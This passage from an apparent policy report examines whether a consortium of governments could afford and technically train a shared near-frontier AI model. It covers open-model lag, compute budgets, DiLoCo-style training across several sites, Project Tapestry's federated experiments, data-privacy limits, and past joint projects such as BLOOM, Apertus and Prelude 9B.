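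Frontier laboratories can also restrict distillation. They may offer their best models only to selected customers, and they object when rivals train on the outputs of their other models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Closed developers' terms generally forbid using their models' answers to train competitors, and a consortium of governments could hardly do so in secret. The consortium could lawfully learn from open-weight models whose licences allow this, as AI Singapore did with Gemma and Qwen, but those models are already several months behind the frontier.

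Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it, so a developer with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier. Epoch admits that the evidence is thin, and a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change the answer. A developer with a tenth of the money can still stay a few months behind the frontier, as Chinese developers have been doing.

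### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI's main measure of how far open models lag behind closed ones is the time since a closed model first matched the best open model's score on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI finds that this lag has averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier version of the estimate gave three months and 7 points. The lag may have grown slightly, or the change may be noise.

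The research group METR collects figures on the longest tasks that a model succeeds at half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Mozilla fitted a trend to these figures and found that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The best closed model can therefore manage tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can at any given time. Either kind of model is usually good enough for work that takes a person an hour, and the difference matters mainly for jobs of around 8 to 12 hours.

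In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that open models lagged closed ones by 3.4 months in June 2026 on a third index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, the level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But by June, Claude Fable 5 was at 60. The lag in months can therefore be short even when the gap in points is large, if the newest closed model has just jumped ahead.

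The lag averages four months but is longer in some fields. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives six to seven months in October 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. A government that wants AI for cyberdefence should plan for a lag of half a year or more.

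Large 4 roughly tied with GLM-5.3, the leading open model, on Artificial Analysis's coding index, so its lag in coding should be close to the average. These measures cover only models that outsiders can test, so the real lag is longer if laboratories keep their strongest systems to themselves.

### The budget at which pooling matters

A country that only wants a usable model of its own does not need partners. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates what Brazil or Mexico would pay to train a model on 10 trillion tokens, using two generations of Nvidia chip and runs of 90 or 150 days. The total is $8 million to $14 million with H100s and $19 million to $32 million with the older A100s, because the country would need more A100s and more electricity for the same work. A government that can wait for the longer run can buy fewer chips.

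Like the estimate for Large 4, these scenarios cover the cost of training but not of a research programme. The models would also be designed for local needs and fall well short of the frontier. Even if staff, data and experiments raised the cost fivefold, Brazil or Mexico could pay it alone. Sharing would save the partners perhaps $100 million between them, but they would have to agree on languages and data.

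Staying a few months behind the frontier costs much more. *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*, a 2025 paper from The ATOM Project, an American campaign for open models, estimated that leading in open models takes clusters of at least 10,000 H100-level chips. At Denain and Wu's rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, a cluster of that size costs $130 million to $260 million a year. MiniMax and Z.ai's R&D compute budgets of $141 million and $216 million fall within that range. If the cost of staying a few months behind grows as fast as the cost of leading, 3.5-fold a year, it is now about $450 million to $900 million a year. Mistral plans to spend about €1 billion on R&D in 2026, including salaries, which is not far above this range. The estimate for Large 4 suggests that a frugal team could manage with less.

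A developer needs roughly $500 million to $1.2 billion a year to stay a few months behind the leading models in late 2026. France, Canada or South Korea could fund that without a treaty, and Canada has just offered Cohere about $1.14 billion, though in stages and only once. The expense would be a heavy burden for Switzerland, Singapore or another small country, but five such countries could share it for $100 million to $240 million each a year. EFAI, the new European laboratory, has initial funding of just over €1 billion. If that has to last five years, EFAI would have little more than €200 million a year, which is too little even if it wanted to build a general language model.

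OpenAI's R&D compute will cost an estimated $25 billion in 2026. If distillation and copying let a pool match the frontier for a quarter of that, it would need about $6 billion this year, or $1.2 billion from each of five partners, before paying staff. If OpenAI's spending triples again in 2027, as it did this year, the pool would need about $19 billion. Without the fourfold saving, it would need $25 billion this year and $75 billion in 2027. Leicht's $500 billion over four years averages $125 billion a year, which seems less extravagant compared with these figures than with any existing European programme.

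Pooling therefore matters most for budgets between about $1 billion and $20 billion a year. Below that range, a large country or a company like Mistral can pay alone, and the reason to share is to avoid duplication. Above it, even a group of rich countries would have to spend on AI at roughly the scale of their defence budgets. A group with $6 billion a year could probably pay for one run near the frontier, but its members would have to promise larger contributions for the following year before seeing the first model.

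## Whether one model can be trained across many sites and on data that stays at home

The chips a pool could use are spread across supercomputers, company data centres and planned gigafactories in many countries. Unless the partners build one very large site, they have to train a single model in several places. Some partners also want to train it on records that can't leave their country. The same technique might solve both problems, though researchers have tested it much more thoroughly for training across sites.

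### Why training chips sit close together

A large training run uses many copies of the same model, each held by a separate group of chips. Each group reads its own batch of text and works out how every weight should change to reduce the error. The groups then average these proposed changes, called gradients, and apply the average to every copy, so the copies match again before the next step. A run may repeat this hundreds of thousands of times. Developers therefore use large clusters of chips in one place, joined by very fast links, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains.

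Suppose two sites try to do this over a 10-gigabit link, which is fast by office standards, with a model of a trillion weights:

1 trillion weights × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 16 trillion bits

16 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes

Getting the average back takes another 27 minutes. If each step needs 20 seconds of computing, the chips then wait almost an hour before starting the next one. A run that takes 90 days in one building would take about 40 years. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek V3 this way over home connections would take 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

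If the sites exchange weights only once every 500 steps, they compute for nearly three hours between exchanges. Waiting for the data to transfer then takes up about a quarter of the total time, which is tolerable. The sites can avoid most of this wait by continuing to train during the transfer.

### How low-communication training works

Researchers at Google DeepMind published the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication training), in 2023. It adapts federated averaging, an older way to train a shared model on many devices without collecting their data. A round goes like this:

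1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, perhaps 500, in the ordinary way.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends the difference to a coordinator.
4. The coordinator averages the differences from all the sites.
5. It treats the average as one large gradient and uses it to change the shared weights. This is the outer update.
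6. Every site receives the new shared weights and begins the next round.

With M sites, where θ stands for the weights:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ at the start − θ at site m)

new θ = outer update of (θ at the start, Δ)

If a weight starts at 1.00 and after 500 steps reaches 1.10 at one site and 1.06 at the other, plain averaging would set it to 1.08. DiLoCo's outer update also uses momentum, so it might set the weight to 1.12 if earlier rounds raised it too. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), momentum produces a much better model than plain averaging does.

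The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the calculation differs from ordinary training and can give a worse result. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo ran up to 500 local steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cut the traffic 500-fold.

Later versions shrink the messages or let sites keep training while they exchange them. A site can round each number it sends to 8 or even 4 bits. It can also send only the largest changes and add the remainder to its next message, so that small changes eventually get through. In Streaming DiLoCo (2025), sites exchange the model one piece at a time and train during the transfers, which spreads the traffic more evenly over time. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops the requirement that all copies match exactly after each round. This makes training more robust to connection failures, and the resulting models are comparable to DiLoCo's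 or almost the same.

Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, is the version best suited to a pool of unequal partners. Its coordinator waits only for a minimum number of updates, plus a short grace period for others to arrive, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight groups of chips from two generations. The slowest group was already 18% behind the fastest before they added random delays.

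| When the coordinator combines updates | Share of time chips spent working | Average on text tests | Average on image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all eight groups report | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one group reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| After one report and a grace period | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Proceeding without waiting hurt results, especially on images, but a brief wait recovered nearly all of the loss. The method also tolerates hardware failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight independent groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that drops failed chips and continues. The finished models scored about the same.

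Extra chips can also join partway through. When Douillard and colleagues quadrupled the number of groups for part of a run, training finished in 62% of the usual time with no clear loss of quality. A supercomputing centre that has chips free only at night could therefore contribute. But the largest model in these tests had 9 billion weights, and Google owned every chip.

### What the partners would lose by splitting up

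With the same total compute, a model gets worse as more sites share the training. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5, according to scaling studies that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI extends the trend to 10,000 participants and estimates that the effect would be the same as cutting compute by a factor of six. By the same trend, five national sites would need about 1.4 times as much compute as one site to train an equally good model, so they would waste a little over a quarter of their compute.

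The previous section estimated that a pool might be able to use about 20,000 H100-equivalents from existing machines. Spread over five sites, they would do the work of fewer than 15,000 at a single site, which is still about one and a half times the size of the cluster that trained Mistral Large 4. The loss could be smaller, because Douillard and colleagues found that their method compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

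The penalty also applies to only part of the budget. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs took less than a tenth of R&D compute, and most experiments are small enough to run at one site. The partners could give each site its own experiments and split only the final run across sites. If they spent $6 billion on R&D compute and a tenth of it on final runs, splitting those runs would waste about $160 million.

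Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining. Most of the computing goes into generating attempts at a task, and a site can do that with weights that are a few steps out of date. The site then sends back only text, which is tiny compared with a full set of weights. This work is becoming a more important part of training, because recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training.

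None of this makes several sites better than one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible ten-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt data centres first. Governments buying new chips would also do better to put them in one place, if they can agree on a location. Low-communication training is most useful for existing chips that can't be moved.

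### The largest runs across separate sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that link their own data centres from volunteers who train a model over the internet. A government pool would fall between them, with a few large sites, decent connections and no single owner.

The companies are far ahead but publish little. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model in several data centres, although outsiders don't know how many or how far apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, who says Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its sites. So a frontier model doesn't have to be trained in one building, but a pool of smaller developers without dedicated fibre can't assume it would get the same results.

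The public evidence comes mostly from start-ups working over ordinary connections. The American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100 chips in 14 groups. The groups trained for about 38 minutes, then paused for 7 minutes to exchange updates, which took up about 16% of the time. For INTELLECT-2, the company used reinforcement learning to train an existing model with 32 billion weights further, with more than 800 machines generating attempts at the tasks. It then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a single data centre. Prime Intellect had already shown that scattered training works, so its choice suggests that a single site is still simpler when one is available.

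*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most impressive run so far. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could take part, and a cryptocurrency network paid the participants. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold.

The table compares the main training runs conducted over the internet with models trained in single data centres. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options, so guessing scores 25%. The operation counts are estimates that assume six operations per weight for each token of text.

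| Model | Trained over | Weights | Tokens | Operations | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | One data centre | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²² | 41.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| K2 | One data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
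| Llama 2 70B | One data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B roughly matches two conventional models of its size, despite being trained on less text. It scores slightly below both on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, which measures whether a model can pick the most sensible ending to a passage. The models were also trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training across distant sites. Training over the internet does not guarantee a decent model. For example, Consilience, from the American company Nous Research, did no better than guessing on MMLU after its first run.

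Covenant's participants were strangers, so a validator checked whether each update reduced the model's errors on samples of text, and whether it helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. This caught people who copied someone else's work. Governments would know who their partners were, but they might still want such a check against faults or sabotage. They would have less use for Covenant's delivery system, which stored every update with Cloudflare, an American company. Fewer people took part than planned, and Lidin and colleagues had to extend the training schedule partway through. A consortium would have the same trouble if a member withdrew its chips.

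TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* describes a run with 100 billion weights on 48 older A100 chips in five American data centres, at about 65% of the speed of a single centre. TAO Daily, which covers the cryptocurrency network that Orion ran on, calls this the largest decentralised run ever announced. Orion has more weights than Covenant-72B, but 48 such chips running at 30% of their peak speed would need about five months to match the computing used to train INTELLECT-1.

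DiLoCoX, a Chinese-designed variant, handled a model with 107 billion weights over a one-gigabit connection. Its developers reported training 357 times faster than with the ordinary method (Import AI (2025) quotes their summary). But 0G, a company that promotes the system, acknowledges that the run lasted only 4,000 steps, on a simulated connection, and that the error was 7.7% higher than with ordinary training. The run tested the software and did not produce a useful model.

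All these runs are small by current standards. Covenant-72B used roughly a fiftieth of the compute that Mistral's cluster could provide for Large 4. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4. Compute for such runs has grown about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for frontier models, and at those rates they would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because it doesn't expect volunteers and small companies to gather enough chips, though it is fairly optimistic about bandwidth. A consortium of governments could plausibly find the chips, but nobody has published a run that shows the method working at the scale a consortium would need.

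### What Project Tapestry has found

Tapestry, the AI Alliance's plan for a shared base model, depends on this kind of training working between separate institutions with different laws and hardware. Its first experiments, called Milestone Zero, ended on 1 September 2026. The participants were BharatGen, Monash University in Australia, Stony Brook University in the United States, and the companies Flower Labs and Aitomatic. They trained and tuned shared models at four sites (BharatGen's in India, Monash's, one in Sydney and one in Virginia) and sent only weights between them.

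Flower Labs brought experience from Photon, its system that also trains models at separate sites and combines the results periodically. Flower (2025) says Photon works over connections slower than one gigabit per second.

The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page reports that when the team halved the number of merges but kept the total amount of training the same, the result was about a third worse. This is a much larger loss than DiLoCo's developers found, possibly because the data was different. In a typical DiLoCo experiment, every site gets a random share of the same text, so the copies of the model drift in similar directions. If an Indian institution and an Australian one each train on their own collections, their copies drift in different directions, and they diverge further the longer the institutions go between merges. If this explanation is right, partners who want to use local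 data will need better connections than the DiLoCo results suggest.

Unequal hardware also caused problems. The Indian site had more chips and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first. By then it had merged only a couple of updates from its partner, and its copy had gained little from Australian data. Google's grace period might not fix this, because Google tested it on speeds that differed by tens of per cent, while national computing centres can differ tenfold. The partners could instead give the slower site less data, but then the countries with the fewest chips would have the least influence on the model.

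Disconnections did less harm. When a site dropped out, the others continued from the last update they had, and none waited longer than a set limit. In a group of countries, a power cut or political dispute in one would therefore not stop training in the others.

The team also tried to adapt a model to a culture by continuing its pretraining on local material. This changed the model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended conversation. In June the AI Alliance had announced progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture, and the September result shows why such claims need careful testing. A ministry that relied on a survey could pay for a culturally adapted model that talked to citizens much as before. Post-training might work better, since it acts more directly on how a model responds.

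The AI Alliance deserves credit for publishing the failure. But it also says on its page that "the science is ready" and only coordination remains. That is hard to reconcile with a one-third loss from less frequent merging and an adaptation method that did not change behaviour.

Milestone One, scheduled for September to November 2026, was to extend training from two sites to many, work out how often unequal sites should merge, and try again on cultural behaviour. It was also to turn draft data rules into an agreement partners could sign. The privacy software developer OpenMined, the web archive Common Crawl and the mobile operators' association GSMA joined for this stage. The AI Alliance had published no results from it by the end of November.

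The roadmap calls for a small model trained from scratch and the first partners' versions by the end of 2026, followed by larger runs in the first half of 2027. A frontier-scale run could be attempted in summer 2027 at the earliest, if the consortium has enough compute, data and money by then.

### What stays private when data stays at home

Tapestry's supporters think data will be the consortium's main advantage. The AI Alliance points to national, scientific and technical databases and to knowledge held inside companies, much of which is missing from the open web. The owners of this data are unlikely to share it with an American laboratory. Partners could also contribute archives in small languages, public records and examples of how experts do their work.

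Data owners could put some of their data into a common collection. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes two legal forms for this. In a data trust, a trustee manages the collection and has a duty to the people the data is about. In a data cooperative, the members own and run the collection together, much like a credit union. Either would suit a newspaper archive better than hospital records, which the owners may not be allowed to share at all.

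Developers can still use data that can't be shared through federated training, in which each site trains on its own records and sends only weight changes. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* describes plans by GENCI, the French supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol to develop such methods. It argues that these methods remove the worry about sending sensitive data abroad, because the data never leaves the country.

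The files themselves stay at each site, but some of the information in them can still get out. Project Tapestry (2026) cites papers from 2019 and 2020 showing that training examples can be reconstructed from the gradients of single steps. It describes its own weight changes as safer because each one combines hundreds or thousands of steps, which dilutes the trace of any one example. This argument is sensible, but dilution reduces the risk without setting a limit on it. A rare record that a site trains on many times could still leave a clear trace.

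Data can also leak through the finished model. Language models can memorise passages, especially repeated ones, and people with the weights can sometimes extract them with the right prompts. Federated training does not prevent this. Every partner receives the merged weights, and anyone can download them if the consortium publishes them.

The technical site for the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* lists several technical defences as work for its security group. Secure aggregation lets the coordinator see only the total of all the updates. It needs a fair number of partners, because with only two, each can subtract its own update from the total and recover the other's. It also makes bad contributions harder to catch. Tapestry wants reviewers to judge each partner's changes, and Covenant's validator scored updates one by one, but neither check is possible if nobody can see an individual update.

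Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the weights, usually by capping each record's influence and adding random noise. It protects the finished model as well as the updates. But the noise also hides rare facts, and those may be why the partners wanted the data.

Keeping data at home helps with legal rules about where it may go, but it doesn't give anyone permission to train on it. Under the EU's data protection regulation, an organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data, no matter where the chips are. A licence that forbids training on a text also still applies when the text stays at home.

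The weights themselves may also be subject to data protection law. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. If a hospital's update is not anonymous, sending it to a coordinator in another country could count as exporting patient data. Tapestry asks contributors to state the origin, licence, privacy status and permitted uses of their data, so it could at least exclude the riskiest data before training starts.

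### Does the extra data improve a general model?

AI Singapore's results are good evidence that local data improves a model for local use, though they show much smaller gains in general ability. AI Singapore got these results without having to share its data with another country.

The case for pooling depends on a stronger claim: that data held by many partners makes one general model better for all of them. The large training runs over the internet don't test this claim because they used public data. Covenant-72B, for example, was trained mainly on a public collection of web pages. Milestone Zero kept local data at each site, but its main findings concern how the sites exchanged updates, and its cultural tuning did not change model behaviour.

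The amount of data is also a problem. If five partners each contributed 200 billion tokens, as much as AI Singapore used for its third version, they would have a trillion, or about 7% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. For now, it is a reasonable guess that a well-chosen 7% could still matter. Developers often save their best text for the end of pretraining, and in Covenant's case that final portion was only about 1% of the total. Models might also learn kinds of reasoning from engineering records or court judgments that they don't learn from web pages.

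A fairly small experiment could test both the method and the data. The partners would train the same model three times, with the same total compute:

1. At one site, on public text.
2. At five national sites, on the same public text, with each site getting mostly its own country's languages.
3. At the same five sites, with part of the public text replaced by data that only the partners hold.

Comparing the first two models would measure how much performance is lost by training apart on uneven data, and comparing the last two would measure how much the private data helps. Outsiders should write the tests, which should cover general knowledge, reasoning, and the partners' own languages and industries. The partners should also hide some invented records in the private data and pay a separate team to try to recover them from the updates and the finished weights.

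Each run could use a tenth of the computing behind Large 4, which is still more than four times what Covenant-72B took. At the rental prices assumed for Large 4, the three runs would cost about $10 million, plus staff. That would be little to spend before committing billions, but a loss that looks acceptable at this size could still grow or shrink in a run a hundred times larger.

If the third model were better at general tasks, the partners would have something that American and Chinese laboratories could not easily buy. If it were better only in the partners' own languages and industries, each country could get much the same benefit by adapting a shared model at home and keeping its data private. The small model that Tapestry plans for the end of 2026 could be a first trial, but the AI Alliance would also have to train a copy at a single site, which is not on its roadmap.

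## What joint training projects have produced so far

Existing joint projects have mostly avoided training across distant sites. The teams behind BLOOM, the Swiss model Apertus and the European model Prelude 9B each did the final training run on one supercomputer. Nvidia planned to train the first model of its Nemotron Coalition on its own cloud service. The partners pooled staff, data or money, so their experience is better evidence about how such groups work than about whether scattered chips can replace a large cluster.

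### BLOOM: a thousand volunteers and one supercomputer

BigScience, a research workshop that ran for about a year, released BLOOM in July 2022. According to Linåker and colleagues, its contributors came from 250 organisations, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models online, coordinated them. France alone paid for the computing, as its research agencies gave about €3 million worth of time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Most other contributors gave working time while their employers paid their salaries, so many organisations shared the cost of labour. If 1,000 people each gave two weeks at a salary of $100,000 a year, their labour cost nearly $4 million, slightly more than the computing.

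About 30 working groups dealt with matters such as data sources, ethics and the licence. A much smaller engineering team, including about half a dozen full-time Hugging Face employees, ran the training with help from engineers at Microsoft and Nvidia. They used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for three and a half months, or about 1.1 million chip-hours. Lambert worries that a consortium can't give training the focus it needs. BigScience avoided some of this problem by opening the preparation to everyone and leaving the training run to a few specialists.

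BLOOM has 176 billion weights, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, which was two years older. Stanford University's HELM comparison in late 2022 placed BLOOM below the original GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B on average. Those tests were mostly in English, which made up only about 30% of BLOOM's training text, so they understate its ability in the other 45 languages it covered.

BLOOM's design was also soon outdated. A few weeks after training began, DeepMind researchers published evidence that, for a fixed computing budget, models perform best when trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, while BLOOM was trained on about two. Google's larger PaLM model had the same weakness, so the mistake was more typical of the period than specific to the consortium.

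BigScience published BLOOM's weights, the code and part of the training data. The licence bans certain harmful uses, so the release would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. BLOOM was also awkward to use, because it takes up 352 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and running it at full precision needs a server with several expensive chips. BigScience made an assistant version, BLOOMZ, which the European Open Source AI Index still listed in August 2026, but BigScience never trained a successor to BLOOM. From 2023, Meta's smaller Llama models gave most developers a better starting point.

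Some of the work outlasted the model. Hugging Face went on to co-lead BigCode, a similar collaboration on models that write code. Four years later, the European consortium behind Prelude used BigCode's StarCoder data.

### Apertus: Switzerland trains, other countries help to serve

Apertus is a joint project of institutions that are nearly all in Switzerland. CSCS (2026), the Swiss national supercomputing centre, names the project's leaders as Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. The telephone company Swisscom is a strategic partner, but Swiss taxpayers pay for the universities and the computing centre. Because the three public institutions share one main funder, they have far less to negotiate than several governments would.

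Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026, ten months after the first version. The team resumed pretraining instead of starting again. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) reports that this added 4 trillion tokens to the smaller model's training and 2 trillion to the larger one's. The new version accepts images and, experimentally, speech. It follows instructions better, can reason before it answers, and can read up to 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. Public AI expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years", but the Swiss AI Initiative was still presenting 1.5 as its newest release in late November.

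LM Studio's *apertus v1.5* reproduces the model's built-in description of itself, which gives 4,096 Nvidia chips over six months and up to 19 trillion tokens. That total is for the smaller model, and the larger one has seen about 17 trillion. With six operations per weight for each token:

6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

H100-class chips running at 30% of full speed would need about 6.6 million chip-hours for this. At the rental prices used earlier, $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the larger model's pretraining cost $10 million to $20 million. All 4,096 chips could have finished it in about 70 days, so the six months probably include the smaller model, interruptions and other work. The cost is roughly half that of Mistral's run for Large 4 and, like the Mistral estimate, leaves out staff and experiments.

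Apertus is fully open, including its logs and intermediate versions, but Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness. Schlag says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Supporters of a shared frontier model who cite Apertus as a working example are therefore citing a project with a different goal.

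Ibrahim counts more than four million downloads in the first year. One person or program can download a model many times, so the named users are more informative. CSCS describes three:

- The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider.
- Researchers at EPFL used it as one of the starting points for MeditronFO, a fully open system for building medical models.
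- Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to prepare local political news and search years of cantonal parliament transcripts.

These users care about where the model runs or what it learned from, and their tasks don't need the strongest model available.

Until recently the developers of Apertus learned little from ordinary users, because developers can't see how people use an open model they have downloaded. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) describes this as the researchers' first direct feedback from real-world use. They had gone a year without such feedback, which a company with its own chatbot gets from the first day and can use in post-training.

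Countries have pooled resources more widely to run Apertus than to train it. The Public AI Inference Utility, the model's official international deployer, offers it through a website and lets developers connect their own software to it. The utility relies on computing power donated by the hosts mentioned earlier, which are in several countries.

The hosts need little coordination. The larger Apertus model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so each host can hold a complete copy on a few chips and answer requests without exchanging data with the others. If a host leaves, the service loses some capacity but the model is unaffected. The hosts also don't have to agree on data or languages, because the Swiss team has already chosen them. Relying on donated chips is risky for a hospital or tax office, though, because a donor may want them back when demand is highest.

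### Prelude 9B: twenty partners and a small first model

OpenEuroLLM is the closest Europe has come to truly pooling resources for language models. It began on 1 February 2025, according to Charles University in Prague, which coordinates it. The project has 20 partners and is led by Jan Hajič of Charles University, with AMD Silo AI, the Finnish laboratory of the American chipmaker AMD, as co-lead. An advisory board brings in external experts, some from outside the EU.

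Several funders share the cost. Kowatek's *Open source LLMs hit Europe’s digital sovereignty roadmap* puts the budget for building the models at €37.4 million, including roughly €20 million from the EU. Sedlák gives a similar total of about 860 million Czech koruna in *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*. Hajič's slides, *OpenEuroLLM* (2025), list EU co-funding rates of 25% and 50%, and national agencies add money for their own partners.

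The budget did not provide enough chips, so the partners had to apply for time on the supercomputers that the EU and European countries buy together through EuroHPC. By June 2025 they had 3 million chip-hours on Leonardo in Italy and 1.5 million on LUMI in Finland. In December, ten months after the project began, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a larger grant of more than 10 million chip-hours on four machines.

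Kowatek suggests that computing may be the biggest expense. But at an assumed $1.50 per chip-hour, all these grants would be worth about $22 million, so the partners' own budget is probably larger than that, and much of it presumably pays staff.

The consortium spent its first year mainly on data, software and small trial models. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (March 2026) set out a plan to release a model with 8 billion weights by the summer. Hajič said at the time that getting enough computing for the final models was still a major problem, and that building such a model within a large consortium was challenging. He thanked "especially the core partners", which suggests that some partners did much more than others. The model was still training in July. The consortium released it in early December, 22 months after the project started, with 9 billion weights.

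OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* announcement gives the main figures for the run: 1,024 chips on Leonardo and about 10 trillion tokens. The same calculation as for Apertus gives:

6 × 9.1 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

Training on Leonardo's A100 chips at 30% of full speed would take about 1.6 million chip-hours, or 66 days on 1,024 chips. That is about a ninth of the computing time the consortium has received, and it would cost roughly $2.4 million at $1.50 per chip-hour.

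English, mathematics and computer code make up 80% of the training text. The other languages share about 2 trillion tokens, an average of around 60 billion each. Much of the text comes from public collections prepared by American organisations, such as Nvidia's Nemotron-CC and Ai2's Olmo-mix, and by European ones, such as HPLT. Prelude therefore can't show whether private national data would give a joint model an advantage.

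The partners built their own tokenizer. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) describes a test on Wikipedia articles in 38 languages, in which the tokenizer averaged 2.12 tokens per word, compared with 2.31 for a version with half the vocabulary. This makes text about 8% cheaper to process. AI Singapore can't easily make such changes to the models it adapts.

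The results are good for a fully open model of this size. KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026) reads the consortium's charts as follows:

| Compared with Prelude 9B | German tests, on average | Several languages, on average |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.5 9B, Apertus 8B and Olmo 3 7B, all fully open | Prelude ahead | Not given separately |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024 | Prelude ahead | Not given separately |
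| Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, from early 2026 | Prelude clearly behind | About level |

OpenEuroLLM describes Prelude as broadly competitive on English tests with other fully open models of similar size. The consortium ran all these tests itself and did not specifically check whether the German questions also appeared in the training text, so outside tests could change the ranking. The charts do suggest that a consortium can make a respectable small model, though a Chinese company's model of the same size is still better in German.

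Prelude's release is almost as open as that of Apertus. It includes the data for the main training phase, the code, the logs and many intermediate versions of the model. If a team finds that Prelude gets Norwegian place names wrong, it can test earlier versions to see when the mistake first appeared. The consortium has not yet published the data for the last phase, about 2 trillion tokens, so nobody outside it can reproduce the whole run.

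### What a base model leaves undone

Prelude is only a base model, so most people can't use it yet. A Finn who asks it when the tax office opens may get three more similar questions, because lists of questions are common in the training text. The model may also produce a fluent paragraph with invented opening hours.

Prelude's test scores are consistent with this, because a base model can do well on tests without being able to hold a conversation. Testers can check which of several answers the model assigns the highest probability as the next text, or show it a few solved examples before the test question.

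The consortium still has to do the post-training, preferably with examples in all of Prelude's languages. This work includes teaching the model when to refuse and testing whether it refuses reliably. An assistant that searches files or runs software also has to be trained to use those tools. OpenEuroLLM warns that Prelude has no safety filtering and that nobody should deploy it as a chatbot in its present form.

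OpenEuroLLM could use other companies' models to write many of the examples, as AI Singapore did, but a fully open project would have to check that those models' licences allow it to publish the results.

The consortium promised a post-trained version within weeks of the December release. Developers can already adapt the base model to a specialised task, and KIberblick found a few outside versions online within a day or two. It is too early to know whether many people will use Prelude.

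### The Nemotron Coalition: a pool with one main sponsor

Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition in March 2026. Turing Post names eight partners: Mistral, Sarvam, Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Perplexity, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. The first three are from France, India and Germany, and the rest are American.

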